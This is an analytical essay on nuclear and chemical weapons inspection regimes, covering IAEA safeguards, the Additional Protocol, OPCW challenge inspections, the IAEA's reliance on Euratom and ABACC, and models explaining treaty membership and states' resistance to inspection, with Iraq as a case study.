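An inspector can seal a container and later check whether anyone has opened it, while cameras record activity between visits. Atomic Energy Commission staff pointed out in a 1965 paper that inspectors can use such measures to tell whether anyone has removed material, without having to measure how much remains. They also conceded that no system short of running the plant, and perhaps not even that, could give complete assurance.

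Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories then analyse the uranium or plutonium particles caught in the fibres. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 5 per cent and a particle from the plant contains 60 per cent uranium-235, the state has to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, since second-hand equipment can carry dust from another country.

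Inspection costs money. The IAEA made more than 3,000 verification visits to over 1,300 facilities in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its members have kept its regular budget almost flat in real terms for most of the time since the mid-1980s, even as the amount of nuclear material has grown. Members also sometimes pay late. In late 2025 they owed about €135 million, enough to threaten the payroll, according to AllMind's summary of an IAEA report. Voluntary contributions fill some of the gap, but they make the inspectorate depend on its richer members. Two governments that inspect each other avoid this problem if both are rich and care about the result.

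None of these checks can take place without the host's consent, and a state may refuse a particular inspector. In 1964 the Israeli press reported fears that unfriendly officials would embarrass Israel by nominating inspectors it would have to reject. Smyth explained that the IAEA avoided this by consulting governments informally before choosing inspectors. At the time its 11 inspectors came from 11 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

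A government can also shut out inspectors, and war can stop their work, as it did in Iran, where the IAEA halted all inspections in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). Rivals who inspect each other face the same problems, but a refusal to the IAEA becomes a matter for its whole Board instead of one aggrieved government.

### From evidence to a verdict

Since the early 2000s the IAEA has planned its checks for each state as a whole, rather than judging each plant in isolation. Analysts work out the routes by which a state could acquire a significant quantity of weapons material. One route might begin with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret processing at a declared plant, and end at a hidden workshop. Staff then choose inspections likely to detect activity along these routes.

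The IAEA also considers six factors specific to the state, including its nuclear industry, its own accounting system and its cooperation with inspectors. This makes better use of a small budget, but two states with similar reactors may be treated differently. Russia and some other members objected that the approach could make safeguards subjective. The IAEA replied that it uses only objective information and gains no new legal rights. The objection still has some merit, because equal treatment is one of the main reasons to prefer an international inspectorate.

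At the end of the year, IAEA staff weigh the evidence and draw a conclusion for each state. The fullest finding, called the broader conclusion, went to 75 states for 2024. Staff reach it only if they find no sign of diversion, secret production at declared plants, or undeclared material anywhere in the country. The IAEA can then reduce routine checks at some plants, which gives the state a practical reason to cooperate.

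The IAEA's Director General reports the agency's safeguards conclusions to its Board of Governors every year. Other countries can read a published summary but cannot inspect the underlying data, because safeguards agreements keep it confidential. They must trust the IAEA's staff, who at least do not work for a rival of the inspected state.

The IAEA's Board consists of governments with their own interests. In November 2025 it passed a resolution telling Iran to provide information without delay, with Russia, China and Niger voting against and a dozen members abstaining, according to South Asian Daily. Politics influences such votes, but it also influences two-party treaties, where the accuser is usually a rival, as with the American claims about Soviet nuclear tests. No single government can veto a Board decision, and a split vote leaves a public record of who dissented.

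### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

This system failed most seriously in Iraq, where inspectors checked the wrong things. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that its reactor fuel was where Iraq said it was. But Iraqi scientists in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at other sites, were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

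The inspectors had little chance of finding this work. Their routine access covered only agreed points in declared facilities, which excluded any building that Iraq did not declare. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel between inspections, but war stopped the plan before Iraq could complete it.

The IAEA's legal mandate already extended to undeclared material, but the agency lacked the information and access to carry it out. In 1993 it began a two-part reform called Programme 93+2. The first part used the IAEA's existing powers, for example to take environmental samples at places inspectors could already visit. The second part needed new legal authority and led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

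The protocol requires a state to report much more than its nuclear material. The extra information includes:

- every building on a nuclear site, whether or not it contains nuclear material;
- nuclear fuel research, even without nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts;
- uranium mines, exports of certain equipment, and plans for the next ten years.

IAEA inspectors may ask to enter any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can visit other declared places to settle a question, and they can ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. The state may use managed access to protect secrets. If it cannot admit inspectors to an undeclared place, it must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

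Under these rules Iraq would have had to describe the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have entered them at short notice. Its secret plants elsewhere would have remained a problem, because the IAEA would first have needed a reason to look there.

An inspectorate's reason to inspect a site often comes from a national intelligence service. In 1993, for example, the United States showed the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Board of Governors satellite photographs of suspected waste sites in North Korea. Governments can choose which secrets to share, so an inspectorate that relies on their intelligence may look hardest at their enemies. The IAEA now has some protection against this, since it can buy commercial satellite images and compare them with its own samples and with trade reports.

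The International Atomic Energy Agency can also reject evidence that governments give it. In March 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had used the story to argue for war. The finding did not prevent the invasion, but it gave other governments an assessment from someone who worked for neither side.

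The protocol's main weakness is that it is optional. The EU (2026) told the Board in June that a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together form the current verification standard. Other governments are unwilling to endorse that position. *International safeguards at 2026 NPT* (Soldier of the Pen, 2026) reports that the final text of the 2026 NPT review conference left out a passage from an early draft that called the combination the "enhanced verification standard" for states that have both.

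Even modest corrections take a long time when every state must agree separately. The IAEA once let countries with little nuclear material suspend most safeguards procedures. Its Board tightened that exemption in 2005, but 15 states still had the old version at the end of 2024. The IAEA (2025) no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

### Chemical inspections and the challenge nobody made

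The OPCW, whose treaty took effect in 1997, has stronger basic inspection powers. All its members must accept inspections of declared sites, and they agree in advance, without signing an additional protocol, that inspectors might come to an undeclared one.

OPCW inspectors first verified the destruction of the more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023. The OPCW also inspects the civilian chemical industry, but it cannot account for chemicals there as the IAEA does for nuclear material, because factories handle such large volumes for ordinary uses that a missing tonne may mean nothing.

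The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous and useful they are. Plants that handle toxic chemicals with limited commercial uses get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and those that handle common industrial chemicals get at least 120 hours. Inspectors check that the plant's activity matches its declaration and look for signs of banned agents, and they can analyse samples on the spot.

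A member that suspects a violation elsewhere can request a challenge inspection. It can ask the OPCW to inspect any site on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team arrives in the country. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but this takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 out of 41. At the IAEA, by contrast, a government that wants action must assemble a majority in favour.

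By the start of 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection. The comparable procedures in the treaties on nuclear-weapon-free regions are also unused, according to the IAEA. The United States has publicly accused several members of breaking the chemical treaty without using the procedure against them, so a lack of suspicions cannot explain why it is unused. This weakens the argument supporters can make that the threat of inspection is enough to deter cheating.

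An accuser has good reasons to hesitate. It might have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused could respond with a challenge of its own. The host can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, which may be long enough to remove evidence. If the inspectors then found nothing, the state could claim to be innocent. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a cheating state may try to use verification this way to get a "clean bill of health".

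Members have preferred less confrontational methods. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to collect and test samples on British soil. The same year, the OPCW's members voted, over Russia's opposition, to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A bilateral commission could not easily have taken on such a job if one of its two governments had objected.

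Syria also shows what these methods can miss. It joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but OPCW staff spent years questioning gaps in its declaration. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have links to the old weapons programme. No member demanded an inspection of a suspected site in Syria during those eleven years, although any member could have.

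## The case for an international body relying on other inspectorates

Euratom inspected Western Europe's nuclear plants before the IAEA did. The treaty that created Euratom took effect in 1958, three years before the IAEA had any safeguards rules, and gave Euratom its own inspectors. Once the NPT required the IAEA to check the same plants, both inspectorates had to account for the same uranium. The IAEA could either repeat Euratom's work or rely on part of it.

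Supporters of recognition first point to the cost of repeating inspections. An international body can instead test a sample of another inspectorate's work. Suppose a regional team measures 100 containers and falsifies ten of the results. If international inspectors pick 20 of those containers at random and measure them again, they will find at least one false result about 90 per cent of the time. The inspectors must choose the containers too late for the other side to change anything, as with the missile checks under New START.

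Recognising regional inspectorates may also bring in governments that would refuse a system relying only on outside inspectors. A state helps to run its regional body, appoints some of the staff and usually gains insight into its neighbours' plants in return, none of which a distant agency offers. But this involvement is also the main reason for distrust, since a regional inspectorate depends on the governments it inspects.

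### Euratom's bargain with the IAEA

Euratom's members have handed some of their legal powers to common institutions. Plant operators must give Euratom design details and operating records. Euratom also inspects the plants and can impose sanctions. When the members without nuclear weapons signed the NPT, they declared that any safeguards agreement must leave Euratom's rights and obligations intact. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) repeats that condition in its preamble.

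Seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed this agreement in April 1973, and it took effect in 1977. France and the United Kingdom, which have nuclear weapons, made separate agreements, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation.

Under the 1973 agreement, Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly statement of changes in stocks. The IAEA then verifies Euratom's findings. It must take account of how effective Euratom's system is, but also make its own measurements and observations.

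Under the original procedure, Euratom told the IAEA in advance what its inspectors would examine, and the IAEA used statistical sampling to decide which inspections to attend. At those inspections, IAEA inspectors did their job by observing Euratom's inspectors wherever possible. They could carry out an activity themselves if it was essential and urgent and nobody had foreseen the need for it. Euratom gave the IAEA its working papers from the inspections the IAEA attended and its reports from the others.

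The two bodies also agreed on a number of inspection days for each plant, which the IAEA could not normally exceed. That limit applied only while Euratom kept sending its reports and carrying out its share of the inspections. If the IAEA thought Euratom had fallen short, a liaison committee of the two bodies had to meet as soon as possible.

The IAEA's Board kept the final judgment, and Euratom gained no say in it. Five arbitrators can settle most disputes under the agreement, but they cannot review a finding by the Board that the IAEA is unable to verify peaceful use.

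Critics called the IAEA's reliance on Euratom self-inspection, because the states under inspection jointly own the inspectorate. Euratom's defenders can answer that its officials work for all the members, and that a Dutch or Belgian government had its own reasons to want a check on West German plutonium. This is a good answer to the fear that one member might cheat, but a weaker one to the fear that members would prefer to deal quietly with a problem that embarrassed all of them. The IAEA's own measurements matter because of this second risk.

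### The 1992 partnership

Observation avoided duplicate measurements but still used a lot of staff, because both inspectorates had to be present for each measurement. Euratom and the IAEA reviewed their work together in 1991. *How EURATOM evaluates five years*, Euratom's account, reports that they concluded inspection in the European Union used far more staff than the IAEA's work elsewhere and wasted resources.

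*Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that the IAEA was spending 450 person-days a year at one plant that made ordinary uranium fuel and 650 at one that made fuel containing plutonium. A person-day is one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom states. Euratom probably took at least as many, although half the total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

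On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and Euratom's commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, signed the New Partnership Approach. It replaced observation with the principle of "one job, one person", under which one inspector would do each task and quality checks would allow both organisations to use the result. The two bodies would also plan inspections together, use the same methods and equipment, and share laboratories.

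The new plan provided for one full stocktaking a year at an ordinary power reactor and three shorter inspections at quarterly intervals. One inspector, from either Euratom or the IAEA, could carry out each shorter inspection. Euratom staff could install and remove the surveillance cameras, which were in sealed units. Devices on the units recorded their locations, so that the IAEA could tell whether the pictures came from the right place. Staff from both bodies reviewed the pictures together in Luxembourg.

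Blix told the IAEA's Board that a real partnership would be acceptable to the members but that delegating safeguards to a partner would not. The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions. In practice, partnership and delegation are hard to tell apart. When a Euratom inspector takes the only measurement, the IAEA depends on that inspector's honesty. It can draw its own conclusion only because it helps design the inspection, can verify the equipment and sends its own staff to other inspections.

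IAEA inspection in these states fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Two large plants also closed in this period, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate the effect of the closures from that of relying on the regional inspectorate. But inspection at one uranium fuel plant in Germany fell from 450 days to 65, which accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction. The IAEA moved some of the freed staff to the new states of the former Soviet Union, where no comparable regional inspectorate existed.

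Relying on Euratom also made the IAEA's arrangements depend on which countries belonged to Euratom. *BREXATOM* (2019) explains that Britain's decision to leave directly affected its safeguards, which were based on a three-way agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. Britain had to expand its national system and negotiate a new agreement with the IAEA. This was manageable because both sides wanted inspections to continue and had time to prepare.

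### Argentina and Brazil check each other

Argentina and Brazil were outside the NPT in 1990, and each had enriched uranium in plants that the IAEA did not safeguard. That November they announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material, began inspecting each other and opened talks with the IAEA, according to a chronology by Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they renounced nuclear explosives and set up ABACC to run the common system. They signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that December, and it took effect in March 1994.

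ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, so each inspector comes from the country with most to fear from a hidden weapons programme there. This makes it harder for one state to cheat alone. However, a two-member body has no neutral members to object if both governments decide to overlook something, so the IAEA's separate check matters more for ABACC than for Euratom.

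The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) reproduces the agreement, which closely follows the Euratom agreement. ABACC collects the operators' reports, keeps the accounts and sends the IAEA monthly statements. It also gives the IAEA its reports on all inspections it carries out under the agreement. When both bodies need samples, they take them together from the same randomly chosen items. The IAEA makes its own measurements, and its Board still judges compliance.

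The South American text gives the IAEA more independence than the Euratom text in a few places. Its protocol requires each body to reach its own conclusions. Each body also examines the design of new plants separately, whereas the IAEA and Euratom were to do this jointly. The agreed number of inspection days is an estimate of the normal effort, not a maximum. The protocol also lacks Euratom's rule that IAEA inspectors should work by observation wherever they can.

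In return, Argentina and Brazil secured a commitment that the IAEA must treat ABACC no worse than any regional system with comparable "functional independence and technical effectiveness". ABACC can therefore ask for concessions that the IAEA gives to Euratom, but only if it meets the same standard.

Brazil and Argentina kept the right to use nuclear fuel in submarines. A state that does so must tell the IAEA through ABACC, promise not to use the material for explosives and agree on special procedures that apply while the fuel is in use. The IAEA learns the total quantity and composition of the material but is not entitled to classified information about the vessel. The Euratom agreement has a similar exception for permitted military uses, so this gap did not originate with ABACC.

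The order of events supports the claim that recognition can bring in reluctant states. Argentina and Brazil accepted IAEA checks on all their nuclear material before either joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In a 1999 letter, the IAEA confirmed that the four-party agreement also met the NPT's safeguards requirement, so the two countries did not have to negotiate another. Civilian governments had also replaced military ones in both countries during the 1980s, and they might have accepted the IAEA eventually without ABACC, though probably not as easily or as soon.

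### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was completing a plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, to enrich uranium for its power reactors. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235. IAEA inspectors who visited found parts of the equipment covered, according to the Arms Control Association.

Brazil said it was protecting commercial secrets from competitors. It claimed its machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that the machines used two magnetic bearings where others used one, and that Brazil worried two hours' warning of a visit would not give it enough time to hide them. Brazil offered to let inspectors test the surrounding area and the uranium entering and leaving the plant. EBC's *Foreign Ministry releases note* (2004) reports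 that the government rejected comparisons with rogue states and was discussing safeguards with both ABACC and the IAEA.

Testing what goes in and out would catch some kinds of cheating. Natural uranium contains about 0.711 per cent uranium-235. If 100 kilograms go in, and the plant makes fuel at 5 per cent and waste at 0.3 per cent, then about 8.7 kilograms of fuel and 91.3 of waste should come out:

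product = 100 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (5 − 0.3) ≈ 8.7 kg

If a kilogram of the fuel went missing, the inspectors' figures would no longer balance, but they would still balance if someone fed in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe and drew off the product the same way. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* warned that such a connection could let Brazil stockpile enriched uranium while inspectors thought the centrifuges were less efficient than they were. Brazil could reply that the IAEA had for years accepted covered centrifuges at a pilot plant run by the Brazilian navy. The Wisconsin Project answered that Resende would be able to enrich enough uranium for dozens of bombs a year.

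In October 2004 the IAEA's inspectors saw the pipes and valves but not all the other parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Later that year Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise that apparently let Brazil keep the bearings covered in the first part of the plant. Seeing the pipes answers much of the Wisconsin Project's objection, because a secret supply of uranium would need its own pipes.

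The IAEA would have faced the same demand for secrecy without ABACC, so the dispute is not evidence that recognizing ABACC weakened the IAEA's access. But Argentine inspectors could not give the IAEA the assurance it wanted, and it still had to negotiate directly with Brazil over what its own staff would see.

### What ABACC did not bring

Neither Argentina nor Brazil has an Additional Protocol. In 2004 Brazil's ambassador in Washington said his government was studying one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*. The European Union, by contrast, negotiated protocols for its 13 members without nuclear weapons and one each for France and Britain, as CORDIS's *EU confirms commitment to the strengthening of nuclear safeguards* reported.

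Without an additional protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that declared material in Argentina and Brazil has stayed in peaceful use. ABACC's good record in checking the accounts of that material does not fill the gap, because a second inspectorate at the same declared plants adds little to the search for undeclared ones. Some governments still treat the four-party agreement as a substitute, including the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Cyber Policy Portal, the group has regarded the agreement as politically equivalent to a protocol since 2011.

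### The recognition rule for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a general rule for recognition instead of a special agreement with one named body. Paragraph 13 of OPCW's *Article IV* covers the storage and destruction of chemical weapons. It requires the Executive Council to limit the OPCW to complementary checks if some members already verify this work under an agreement of their own. First, the Council must be satisfied that:

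- the agreement's verification provisions are consistent with the Convention's;
- the way the parties carry it out gives sufficient assurance that they are complying with the Convention;
- the parties keep the OPCW fully informed about their verification.

Even then, the OPCW may monitor how the parties carry out the agreement, and they must still send it their full declarations. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) applies the same rule to former weapons factories but not to inspections of the civilian chemical industry.

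A state with chemical weapons normally pays for verification of their storage and destruction, but if the Council recognises a bilateral agreement, all OPCW members share the cost of the organisation's remaining checks. This gives states with chemical weapons a financial reason to inspect each other properly.

The agreement that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed on 1 June 1990 was the obvious candidate for recognition. It committed the United States and the Soviet Union to begin destroying their chemical weapons by the end of 1992 and to keep no more than 5,000 tonnes each after 2002. Each could monitor the other's destruction work, inspect its declared sites and make trial challenge inspections elsewhere, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 1989 agreement had provided for data exchanges and trial visits.

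The two countries never brought the 1990 agreement into force. GAO (1994), the auditing office of the US Congress, found that they still disagreed over the number of inspections, the procedures and the conversion of old weapons factories to civilian use. Russia also lacked the money and technology to destroy its stockpile. It had declared 40,000 tonnes, destroyed none, and said it needed $1 billion in foreign help.

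By 2002 Russia was telling the United States that the agreement had "outlived its usefulness". According to Bowman's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), Russian officials had calculated that bilateral verification would cost more than OPCW inspection. American officials still wanted the agreement, partly because US intelligence believed Russia's declarations were incomplete. But once the OPCW existed, Russia had little reason to admit American inspectors as well.

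Because no bilateral agreement was in force, the OPCW had no bilateral verification to recognise, and its own inspectors verified the destruction of both stockpiles. These held the great majority of the chemical agents that members of the Convention declared, so a rule meant to prevent duplication saved the OPCW almost no work on its largest job. Members lost only money and staff time as a result. But if the Convention had left the two owners to check each other's stockpiles, nobody would have had the right to verify most of the world's declared chemical weapons.

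### Conditions for relying on another inspectorate

The two nuclear agreements and the chemical rule have several requirements in common, despite the different histories behind them.

| Condition | Euratom | ABACC | Chemical weapons rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors do not answer only to the state they inspect | Officials of the whole community | Inspectors from the other country | Inspectors from the other party, under the 1990 agreement |
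| The international body can check for itself | IAEA makes its own measurements | IAEA makes its own measurements | OPCW makes complementary checks and can monitor the agreement |
| It sees the other inspectorate's results | Accounts, inspection reports and some working papers | Accounts and inspection reports | Parties must keep the OPCW fully informed |
| Both use compatible methods | Agreed technical procedures | Compatible criteria and procedures | Provisions consistent with the Convention |
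| It makes its own judgement | IAEA Board | IAEA Board | OPCW Executive Council |
| Reduced checks depend on performance | Euratom must keep reporting and inspecting | ABACC must keep reporting and inspecting | Council must find that the agreement gives sufficient assurance |

The recognised inspectorate must also be technically good enough for the international body to rely on its work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought that the IAEA could extend parts of its partnership with Euratom to other places only where the technical capabilities existed. Euratom had more than 30 years of experience, its own laboratories, and staff who were often or permanently present in the plants. If a new inspectorate with a few borrowed officials signed the same agreement, the IAEA would save little work because it would have to repeat most of the inspectorate's measurements.

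The failure of the 1990 agreement suggests that an international body relying on other inspectorates needs the legal right to take over all the inspections, and enough inspectors to do so. The OPCW had that right from the start because the Convention made full inspection the rule and recognition the exception. The IAEA has a similar right on paper, since its agreed limits on inspection lapse if Euratom or ABACC stops doing its part. But if a partner stopped, the IAEA would have to bring back or replace every inspector it had moved elsewhere because that partner was doing the work.

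## What decides the choice: uneven costs, number of parties and secrecy

Argentina and Brazil set up their own inspectorate and also let the IAEA in. Around the same time, the United States and the Soviet Union opened their missile bases only to each other's inspectors. Some political scientists explain such differences by what it costs to bring each state into an agreement, and others by what inspectors might learn besides whether a state is complying.

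### The price of getting states to join

Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, imagine a "founder", a powerful state or small group that wants others to accept a rule. Each of the others gives something up by obeying, its compliance cost, and joins only if the founder makes up the loss, for instance with aid, trade or military protection.

A single treaty offers every state the same terms. The founder must make those terms generous enough for the most reluctant state it wants to include, so all the others get more than they need to join. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate deals avoid it, but the founder has to negotiate, draft and police each one.

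Suppose five states have compliance costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and every agreement costs 4 to negotiate, however many states sign it. The founder could bring in all five in these ways:

| Method | Paid to the states | Negotiating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty | 5 × 10 = 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Five separate deals | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10 = 20 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 40 |
| Treaty pitched at 4, plus a side deal with the fifth state | 4 × 4 + 10 = 26 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 34 |

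The mixture is cheapest because the first four states have similar costs. Paying each of them 4 wastes only 6 in total, which is less than three more negotiations would cost. If all five states had a cost of 4, a single treaty would cost 24 and separate deals 40. Cheaper negotiations favour separate deals, so if the states kept their original costs but each agreement cost only 1 to negotiate, five separate deals would cost 25 and the mixture 28.

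The founder can also leave a state out. Including the fifth state adds 14 to the cost, so a founder who thinks its membership is worth less than that should include only the other four. Thompson and Verdier expect the most exclusion where compliance costs are uneven and negotiation costs are high.

This assumes that the founder knows each state's cost. If it doesn't, every state has a reason to claim a cost of 10, and the five separate deals come to 70 instead of 40, while the single treaty still costs 54. Uncertainty about what states would accept is therefore a reason to offer them all the same terms.

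Thompson and Verdier compare these predictions with four areas of international law. Investment rules consist mainly of more than 2,700 two-state treaties, most based on a standard text that makes them easy to negotiate. Human rights law consists mainly of broad treaties open to all states. Trade law combines a world agreement with many smaller ones, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change set different emission targets for different members within one treaty. The four areas fit the predictions, but Thompson and Verdier chose the cases and judged which costs were high themselves. They also concede that earlier choices and the bargaining power of rich countries explain some of the results.

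### Who joined the nuclear treaty, and at what price

Verdier (2008) used the same reasoning to explain the NPT in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. The founders were the existing nuclear powers. How much the other states lost by joining depended mostly on how much they feared a neighbour, since each was giving up a weapon the neighbour might acquire.

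States that gave up little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, joined quickly on the treaty's own terms. Others needed additional pressure or incentives. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its forces in the country. South Korea gave up the plant. Israel, India and Pakistan would have given up so much by joining that no acceptable offer would have brought them in, and they never joined.

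Verdier tested this on data for 157 countries, 151 of which ratified the NPT. In any given period, a state with a long-running rivalry against a neighbour was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar state without one. A formal American or Soviet promise of defence raised the rate by 71 per cent. But Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, ratified at less than half the usual rate. Verdier had no ready explanation. Some may have needed the NPT less, since Argentina and Brazil, for example, accepted IAEA checks on all their nuclear material before joining it.

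Inspection appears in Verdier's model only as a probability. If a state expects to gain some amount by cheating, the founders can deter it when

reward + threatened punishment ≥ gain from cheating ÷ chance of being caught

If the gain from cheating is 6 and inspectors catch three cheats in four, the reward and punishment must add up to 8. If they catch only one in four, the total rises to 24. Poor inspection means each member requires larger rewards or punishments, and Verdier expects founders to respond by leaving more states out.

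The ratification record is consistent with this. States joined at half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when nuclear exporters had stopped coordinating their export controls and IAEA inspection was weak. Ratifications picked up after governments tightened both. But the Cold War ended at the same time, and Verdier's figures cannot separate its effect from that of the tighter controls and inspections.

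These models explain what founders offer states to get them to join. They don't explain who should do the inspecting, and Verdier's formula works the same way whoever employs the inspectors. Applying the models to inspection is an inference that treats admitting inspectors as part of a state's compliance cost. On that assumption, the models suggest standard inspections for the many states with little to hide and special terms for the few with a lot to hide.

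Under the IAEA's arrangements, most NPT members have the standard safeguards agreement, while the nuclear-weapon states choose which plants to open to inspection. The same inspectorate works under both sets of rules, so uneven costs can explain why states get different terms without explaining why some of them choose different inspectors.

The argument about negotiating effort transfers more easily, although it doesn't apply to agreements between two states. With two parties, a general treaty and a separate deal are the same document, so New START's two-party form is no evidence that bilateral agreements are easier to negotiate. As more states join, separate deals take increasingly more effort than one general treaty, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. In a February 2026 speech, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, presented New START's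 expiry as forcing the United States to move beyond older ideas of arms control, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), which is based at a US weapons laboratory.

### When inspection gives too much away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use the transparency-security trade-off to explain why states keep paying for arms races that both sides would be better off without. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspection. In their model of the trade-off, state B might secretly arm and state A wants to monitor it.

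Call t the chance that A catches B if B cheats. In simplified form, B will keep the agreement if

t × (what B loses if caught) ≥ what B expects to gain by cheating

If B stands to gain 6 and to lose 10, t must be at least 0.6. This minimum is what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Letting in more inspectors raises t, but it also teaches A where B's forces are and how to defeat them. At some level of openness, A would do better by attacking or arming against B than by keeping the agreement. B will not go beyond that level, which sets the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

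minimum t that deters cheating ≤ maximum t that is safe for B

Suppose A needs at least a 0.6 chance of catching B cheating. If A's satellites and spies already give it a 0.7 chance, the two can make a deal without inspectors. If they give it only 0.3, but B can safely let the chance rise to 0.8, the two can agree on inspections that bring it to between 0.6 and 0.8. If B can safely let it rise only to 0.5, no amount of inspection satisfies both states.

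Coe and Vaynman's full model also includes the cost of arming and the chance that it succeeds quickly. They show that if opening up were not dangerous, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could keep opening up until A was satisfied. Distrust alone is therefore not enough to prevent an agreement.

The danger that inspections will expose secrets depends on what the agreement limits and what else is nearby. Plants that make plutonium or enrich uranium are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, takes little space and could happen on any of a country's military bases, so checking a ban on that step would expose far more.

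The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are an early example. Britain, the United States and other powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies would almost certainly see it. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian to military production. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal how low its stocks of war material were. Britain wanted to hide this from France, among others, even though it had promised to defend France, so inspection can harm a state even when the inspector is a friend.

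Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study make up about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't establish that the trade-off caused the spending. Governments also had reasons to exaggerate their worries about secrecy, or to demand inspections they expected the other side to refuse, as President Nixon apparently did during SALT. Internal records are better evidence than negotiating positions, and Coe and Vaynman cite some, including a 1951 CIA report comparing what thorough inspection would reveal about the Soviet Union with what it would give away about the United States.

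### Iraq and the inspectors, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up all its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declarations and report to the Council, which would decide whether to lift sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association, the burden of proof was explicitly on Iraq.

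Coe and Vaynman use the case to show the trade-off at its worst. Iraq could have rearmed quickly because it had already built chemical and biological weapons, come close to building a nuclear one and kept its experts. The United States could not rely on its own monitoring, because American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war and most of the biological programme for years afterwards. The full extent came out only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

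But thorough inspection threatened Saddam personally. The Special Security Organisation, which Iraq used to hide weapons work, also protected him. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal a weapons programme. Meanwhile the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether an inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved palaces, the security organisation's sites or similar places.

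The American occupiers later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq resisted to protect the regime, while American officials took its resistance as a sign of guilt. Their explanation fits the later years better than the early ones, when Iraq was hiding weapons work.

The two researchers also argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up completely and there would have been no war in 2003. That goes further than the evidence, because it assumes Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about the weapons. The efforts to overthrow him give some reason to doubt that.

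Iraq's suspicion of the inspectors had some basis. In January 1999, Lippman and Gellman reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the United States had listened to the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest guards for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, which was meant to reveal how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), US officials said that any other intelligence was a by-product, and denied that they and UNSCOM had worked together to overthrow Saddam.

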